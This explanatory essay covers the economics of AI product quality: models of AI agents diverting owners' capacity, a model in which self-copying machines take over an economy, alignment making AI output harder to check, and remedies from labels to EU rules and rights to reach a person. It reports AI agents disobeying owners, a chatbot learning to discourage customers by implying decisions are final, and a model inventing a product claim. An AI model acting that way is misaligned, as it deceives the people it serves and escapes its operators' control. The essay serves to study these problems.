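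With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy has three possible equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The chance of disaster is about 14% in the lowest case and 99% in the highest. The middle case is unstable because small changes in what agents expect would move the economy towards one of the others. Identical firms with identical agents can therefore do well or badly depending on what everyone expects.

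A market left to itself can install too much AI. Each investor ignores that more AI raises wages, which makes useful work less attractive to every agent, and ignores its own contribution to the shared risk. In Pinter's example, firms install a capacity of 1 when 0.86 would be best.

When there are two industries, the market can install too little AI in one of them. Suppose people want software and consumer devices together. More AI in the device industry produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software industry's agents then have more reason to do useful work. If this effect is strong enough, total diversion falls and everyone benefits. But device makers pay for the extra AI without receiving all the gains, so they may install too little. The effect disappears when buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

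Spending more on checking doesn't always help either. If every firm checks its agents more closely, useful production rises, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. It is better to shift a little money from installing AI to checking it, because that reduces diversion without sacrificing production.

Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values for the one-industry version. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, at least for now. As Pinter says, the exercise mainly helps make the assumptions explicit. Asking AI models how far firms can trust AI is also somewhat odd.

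Pinter's agents disobey their owners, so the model concerns direct alignment, with damage to society as a side effect. It also leaves out quality that buyers can't see. In the model, prices limit disobedience because the capacity that agents divert produces nothing a firm can sell. But a newspaper can sell invented quotations as easily as real ones if readers can't tell the difference. When buyers can't tell work that scores well from work that is good, prices no longer reward useful work and should limit disobedience much less.

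Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme version of that failure, from a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some mutant machines copy themselves faster than normal, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from good ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and the economy uses AI to make more AI, leaving nothing for people to consume. The model isn't a forecast, but it shows how much ordinary arguments for markets depend on buyers being able to tell good from bad.

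### Could better alignment make things worse?

Cao argues that alignment does little to keep skilled people in the market and may drive them out faster. In Cao's model, buyers stop checking work when checking costs more than it saves. An aligned AI avoids obvious errors, follows the expected format and cites sources more reliably, so people use it for more tasks and its work becomes harder to distinguish from careful human work. As a result, fewer buyers find it worthwhile to check.

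Cao calls alignment "largely orthogonal" to this problem, or nearly independent of it, but actually argues that alignment can make the problem worse. The argument is also mainly about the loss of human skill. Whether buyers lose depends on whether alignment improves the work itself or only its appearance.

In the earlier example, human work is worth 10 to a buyer and AI work 3, so a check that is half reliable is worth up to 3.5. Suppose the check costs 2. If alignment makes AI work look better without improving it, the check might become only a quarter reliable. It is then worth at most 1.75, so buyers stop checking and go on receiving work worth 3 instead of 10. If alignment also raises the value of AI work to 8, buyers still stop checking, but they lose at most 2 by doing so.

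Both effects could happen at once in different places. Citing real sources more often makes a model better as well as more convincing, while learning to sound sure of itself only makes it more convincing. Cao does not measure which effect is larger. The UK exam experiment shows that AI work has become hard to spot, but not that alignment was the reason.

Alignment can also make checking cheaper. A model that flags its uncertain output shows a human editor where to look, and the experiment with flagged words in translations suggests this could help with the worst errors. Cao accepts part of this, and thinks tools that record how a piece of work was made could partly offset the problem. But platforms and reviewers mostly judge the finished work, and someone would have to pay for the records and read them.

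### Isn't this just an ordinary market failure?

A sceptic could say that we don't need a theory of alignment to explain any of this. Shops sold flimsy furniture and companies hid their phone numbers long before language models existed, and Akerlof and Spence had explained the main mechanisms by 1975. Cao's account supports the sceptic on this point, because it requires only firms that choose cheap work and buyers with limited time, and involves no deceptive AI or loss of control.

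For the phone company, the sceptic is largely right. The company's chatbot is profitable because customers bear most of the harm, and the same could be true of a badly designed phone menu. Calling the chatbot misaligned adds nothing to the explanation and might distract people from the company's incentives.

Alignment theory is more useful when training makes a product worse in ways that nobody chose. A phone menu stays as bad as it was when the company installed it, but a chatbot that the company keeps retraining to raise its containment rate can find new ways to discourage people that no manager thought of, such as asking for the account number again or implying that a decision is final when it isn't. In El and Zou's experiment, nobody told the model to invent the silicone. The harm can also spread faster than an ordinary defect, because thousands of firms may build on the same model.

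One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the company would do if it could see everything its AI did. If it would leave the system alone, as the phone company would, the problem is incentives, and if it would want to fix the system, the problem is direct alignment. An honest shop would want to remove the silicone claim, while a dishonest one might be pleased with it.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would affect the phone company and the shop differently. The phone company already knows that its chatbot gets rid of customers with difficult contracts, so it would change its policy the next day if it had to pay for all the harm. The shop would first have to find the false claims. Checking 1,024 sales pitches against the product descriptions, at two minutes each, would take 34 hours and turn up about 27 misleading ones.

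## What can keep quality up?

The right remedy depends on what lowered quality. Labels help readers who can't tell AI work from human work, but not a phone customer who already knows a chatbot is answering. That customer needs the company to bear more of the loss from a bad answer, or a way to reach a person. Minimum standards suit markets where good work is disappearing, and upload limits suit those with too much work to sort through. Each remedy has drawbacks, some of them for the buyers it is supposed to protect.

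### Labels

In 2022, Luca Cian of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business and three colleagues published two experiments on AI-written news with more than 4,000 participants. Labelling a story "AI-generated" cut people's trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

So the label didn't help readers tell true stories from false ones. If people believe 70% of true stories and 40% of false ones, and a label takes 10 points off both, the gap is still 30 points. The label can only warn readers about AI stories as a group. That warning is sometimes justified, as in the American newspapers where 41% of AI-written articles and 5% of human-written ones contained an invented claim. But a bare label reduces trust just as much in a draft that an editor has checked.

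Some of the lost trust has little to do with accuracy. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers rated labelled articles as accurate and fair but still trusted them less. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites another in which people distrusted even true headlines because they assumed AI had written the whole text. But the consequences may be limited. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a representative survey experiment in the UK in which labels made people less interested in a policy they read about but had no significant effect on whether they supported it.

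Missing labels can mislead readers too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI images made people more willing to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made images. Some extra trust in unlabelled work is reasonable. If a fifth of articles are AI-written, the error rates above hold, and publishers label half of the AI-written ones, invented claims appear in 9% of unlabelled articles. That is lower than the 12% for all articles, but still nearly twice the rate for human-written ones.

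Publishers can lose business by being honest about their use of AI. In a survey Cian cites, 94% of news readers wanted to know when journalists use AI, and 92% wanted proof that people had checked the result. Yet *Unspectacular Feed* reports that when news sites gave detailed disclosures, readers checked sources more but trusted the sites less and subscribed less, even though they said they preferred the detail. People also reacted better to AI images when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money, which is the honest explanation when AI replaces people because it is cheaper.

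### Will creators label their own work?

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that can either rely on its own detector or also require creators to label AI work. Creators decide whether to obey. Labelled work earns less because viewers value it less. Unlabelled AI work earns the full amount unless the detector catches it, in which case viewers value it less because of the deception and the platform adds a penalty.

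A simplified example with invented numbers shows when a creator would label an AI-made video. The video would earn $100 if viewers took it for human work, and labelling it reduces that by 20%. The detector catches half of unlabelled AI videos, and a creator who is caught loses 35% of the earnings plus a $10 penalty. Labelling leaves $80 and not labelling leaves $77.50 on average, so the creator labels. If the detector caught only 40%, not labelling would leave $82 on average, so the creator wouldn't label. The creator also wouldn't label if the detector still caught half but AI improved until the video earned $300 while the penalty stayed at $10, because labelling would then leave $240 and not labelling would leave $242.50 on average.

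In the full model, a disclosure rule is worthwhile only when AI work is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. When AI is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using it, without improving what viewers see. When AI is very good, the rule discourages good work. Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform should enforce the rule strictly at first and eventually stop as AI improves. Creators as a group are worse off under the rule even when it is worthwhile.

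"Pays" here means raises the platform's profit, which isn't the same as helping viewers. The model also takes viewers' discount on labelled work as given. If viewers are right to discount it, a label that costs the creator 20% is working as intended.

### What European law requires

The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Chatbot providers must tell users they are dealing with AI, and providers of generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU is still writing the common technical standards, as the Chinese news site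 凤凰网 reported on 2 December in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效* (2026), so companies don't always know what a compliant mark looks like.

Visible labels on text cover much less. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that publishers must label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Spell-checking or a quick sign-off isn't enough to qualify for this exception. The duty doesn't cover fiction, product descriptions or chatbot replies that only one user sees.

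A European newspaper that worked like the Cleveland newsroom could therefore probably skip the label if it kept records of its checks, which seems right. Readers of self-published romance novels get no visible label. The machine-readable marks might help them indirectly, because companies that sign the EU's voluntary code must offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. A bookshop could then check a manuscript cheaply if the AI's maker had complied and the mark had survived editing.

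### Making firms pay for mistakes

Labels don't help when buyers already know what they are getting and the firm doesn't bear the harm. One remedy is to make the firm pay for the harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled that out. The tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's defence, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

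The decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt also had two advantages that most customers lack. The airline's refusal to pay exposed the mistake, and a screenshot proved it.

The hospital in the earlier example checks its translations too rarely because it bears only a tenth of the harm from a serious error. Making it liable for all the harm would solve the problem if every injured patient claimed compensation. If only one in ten discovers the error and wins, the hospital still bears only a tenth of the harm on average, unless courts award ten times the damage.

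Ordinary customer service is more promising, because the firm saves little on each customer. The phone company that hid its human agents saved $5.56 for each extra unsolved problem. If such a problem costs the customer $60, hiding the agents would lose the company money once about 9% of those customers won compensation. Few people will bring a claim for $60, so compensation would probably have to come through a regulator or a group lawsuit.

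Liability for wrong answers also gives a firm a reason to have its chatbot answer fewer questions. A chatbot that only links to the policy page gives no answers that anyone can sue over, but it doesn't help a customer with an unusual problem.

### Rights to reach a person

*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes how Amy Pollick asked PayPal for help after hackers emptied an account holding $125. An automated assistant offered to connect Pollick to a person, but when Pollick typed "Yes", it repeated the offer. This happened four times.

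Most existing rights to human help wouldn't have covered Pollick, because they apply only to decisions that a law treats as significant, such as those about credit, jobs or medical care. The table shows these rights as of early December 2026.

| Law | When a person must be available | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | After an automated decision with serious effects | In force since 2018 |
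| Physicians Make Decisions Act (California) | When a health plan denies care | In force since 2025 |
| Directive 2023/2673 (EU) | When someone buys financial services at a distance through a chatbot or robo-adviser | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
| Law 10/2025 (Spain) | Whenever a customer of a large firm or basic service asks | In force, but firms have until 28 December 2026 to comply |
| AB 1609 (California) | Whenever a customer of a large firm asks, during business hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
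| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | After an automated decision on something important goes against the consumer | Starts January 2027 |

According to a European Parliament summary, the financial directive gives buyers a right to human help in understanding a contract, so it doesn't cover later complaints. In the United States, a consumer agency promised a similar federal rule in 2024 but never proposed one.

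Spain has the broadest of these laws. Tirant (2025), a Spanish legal publisher, explains that firms may use bots but must provide a person whenever the customer asks. Existing rules for finance and telecoms take precedence, and the new law only fills the gaps. California's law (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) covers firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or book a call within one business day. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but only public prosecutors can bring a case. The law exempts phone services that comply with the state's telecoms rules, so much of both laws might not apply to the phone company in the earlier examples.

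California's law also does not require that the person have any authority. It defines a "customer service agent" as a human who provides service, so an agent who cannot refund a charge satisfies the definition. Colorado's law goes further by requiring that the reviewer be trained and able to overturn the decision.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) opposed a June draft of AB 1609, arguing that it would be expensive and might worsen service and raise prices. In the containment example, making human agents easy to reach is worth the cost if a solved problem is worth more than $5.56 to the customer. But if 300 of the 600 customers the chatbot would have helped also asked for a human agent, costs would rise by $1.50 per customer, and customers with hard problems would wait behind customers with easy ones.

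According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Zendesk, which sells customer-service AI, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This saves its clients from paying for both the AI and a human agent to handle the same conversation. But it also gives Zendesk a reason to keep customers from reaching human agents, unless someone checks that the problem was solved.

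### Minimum standards and certificates

When bad work is driving out good work because buyers can't tell them apart, a government can ban the worst. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) shows when this helps, extending Akerlof's argument to professions such as medicine.

In Akerlof's used-car example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, and nobody trades. If inspectors bar every car with quality below two thirds, all the remaining owners will sell at a price of 2. The average car then has quality 4/3, which buyers value at exactly 2, so every car that passes can be sold. This captures 89% of the possible gain from trade, and the barred cars wouldn't have sold without the standard either. But at that price the sellers keep the whole gain, so buyers benefit only if the standard is somewhat higher and they don't bid the price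 up.

Leland found that a standard is more likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, demand doesn't depend much on price, better quality is cheap to provide, and buyers have little use for low quality. A hospital's discharge instructions fit these conditions well, since a check costs €12 and a wrong dose can harm the patient. Leland also expected a profession that sets its own standard to set it too high more often than too low, since excluding rivals raises its members' pay. For example, a rule written by translators might stop a small shop from using machine translation for a Spanish product page, even though the shop would never have paid a translator.

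Standards do the most damage where buyers can judge quality for themselves. In the earlier example, with human work priced at 0.5 and AI work at 0.05, banning the AI version would cut consumer surplus from 0.172 to 0.125. Three eighths of the population would go back to buying nothing, and another quarter would buy human work even though they don't think it is worth the extra money.

Certifying human work leaves the cheaper AI version on sale. In the lemons example, buyers get a surplus of 4 from human work they can recognise and 2.5 from AI work, so they would pay up to 1.5 per piece for a reliable certificate. Certificates are hard to make reliable because the certifier has to be able to judge the work, which is expensive for a single translated letter, and a certifier that sellers pay has a reason to pass everyone.

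Regulators also tend to set standards for things they can count. Spain's law requires firms to answer 95% of calls in under three minutes, according to Qué!'s *El BOE obliga a atender las llamadas de atención al cliente* (2026), but a firm could meet that target without solving any customer's problem.

### Limits on volume

No single seller has a reason to stop cluttering a market, so the platform has to act. In September 2023, Amazon limited self-publishers to three new books a day, which still allows more than 1,000 a year from one account. The limit may have stopped a few extreme cases, but monthly e-book releases roughly tripled by late 2025.

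If Amazon charged $20 per title, someone who uploads 1,000 books that earn $5 each would lose money, while a novelist who expects to earn $500 would barely notice. The fee would also discourage a local historian who expects to sell three copies. Amazon could refund it after a few sales, though uploaders might then buy their own books to get it back.

Human review is more affordable than it sounds. Reviewing 300,000 new e-books a month for ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $1 million a month, or about $3.33 a book. Ten minutes is enough to catch gibberish or a fake biography, but not a wrong dose in a book on herbal medicine. On the stock-image platform that reviewed every submission and enforced its AI labels, sales rose with no loss of measured quality.

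Limits can also make readers worse off. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI titles raised the consumer surplus from e-books by 7.2% in 2025. If the new books are as good as the old ones, a limit mainly protects authors' incomes, which may be worth doing even though readers lose out.

### When more competition lowers quality

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) shows how relying on competition to pass AI savings on to buyers can backfire. In the paper's economic model, one company owns a general AI model, and two rival firms pay to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and then sell products such as legal assistants. Fine-tuning improves quality but costs money, which a firm recovers from its profit on each customer.

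Suppose better fine-tuning would cost a firm $1 million and win it 10,000 customers. If the firm earns $150 on each, the investment pays. If a new policy forces prices down until the firm earns $80 on each, the extra customers bring in only $800,000 and it doesn't invest. Each existing customer saves $70 but loses an improvement that might have been worth $100. If fine-tuning cost $2 million, the firm wouldn't invest with or without the policy, so existing customers would save $70 each without losing an improvement.

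In the model, policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. As computing gets cheaper, these policies may stop helping consumers, while subsidies for computing may begin to help them.

In Qian and colleagues' model, policies that strengthen competition on quality always help consumers. They give the example of US regulators acting against firms that exaggerate what their AI can do, such as DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". Such policies reduce sellers' profits, so sellers will probably resist them. The model has only one supplier and two sellers, and it does not cover human work. Still, buyers can already compare prices fairly easily, so helping them compare quality probably adds more than helping them compare prices.

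### What a firm can do on its own

A firm that wants to keep quality up can start by measuring whether it solved its customers' problems. It can follow up with "contained" customers, as suggested earlier. In the containment example, about 35% of them had given up, and the firm could estimate that share to within about five points by calling 400. At $5 a call, this would cost $2,000, which is little for a company with a million contacts a month. The estimate would be off if people who gave up were less likely to answer, so the company should compare contained customers with those its agents served.

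A newspaper can do the same with errors by closely checking 20 AI articles and 20 human-written ones. If its AI articles were as bad as those that Russell and colleagues checked, about eight of the 20 would contain an invented claim, compared with one of the 20 human-written articles. At an hour per article and $40 an hour, checking all 40 would cost $1,600. An editor who counted only the number of articles published would miss this difference.

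A company that keeps offering human service can still serve customers who value it, and can better measure the quality of its AI. If it sends a random few percent of its simple cases to people, it can compare the AI with human agents on the same kind of problem, and those agents keep the skills they need for hard cases.

The danger in charging extra for a person is that a firm selling two versions can gain by making the cheaper one worse, so that more customers pay for the better one. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes a cheaper IBM laser printer that was the standard model with added code to slow it down. A phone company that charges $5 to speak to an agent has the same reason to leave its free chatbot unhelpful. Customers could spot this more easily if the company published the share of problems that the chatbot and the agents each solve.
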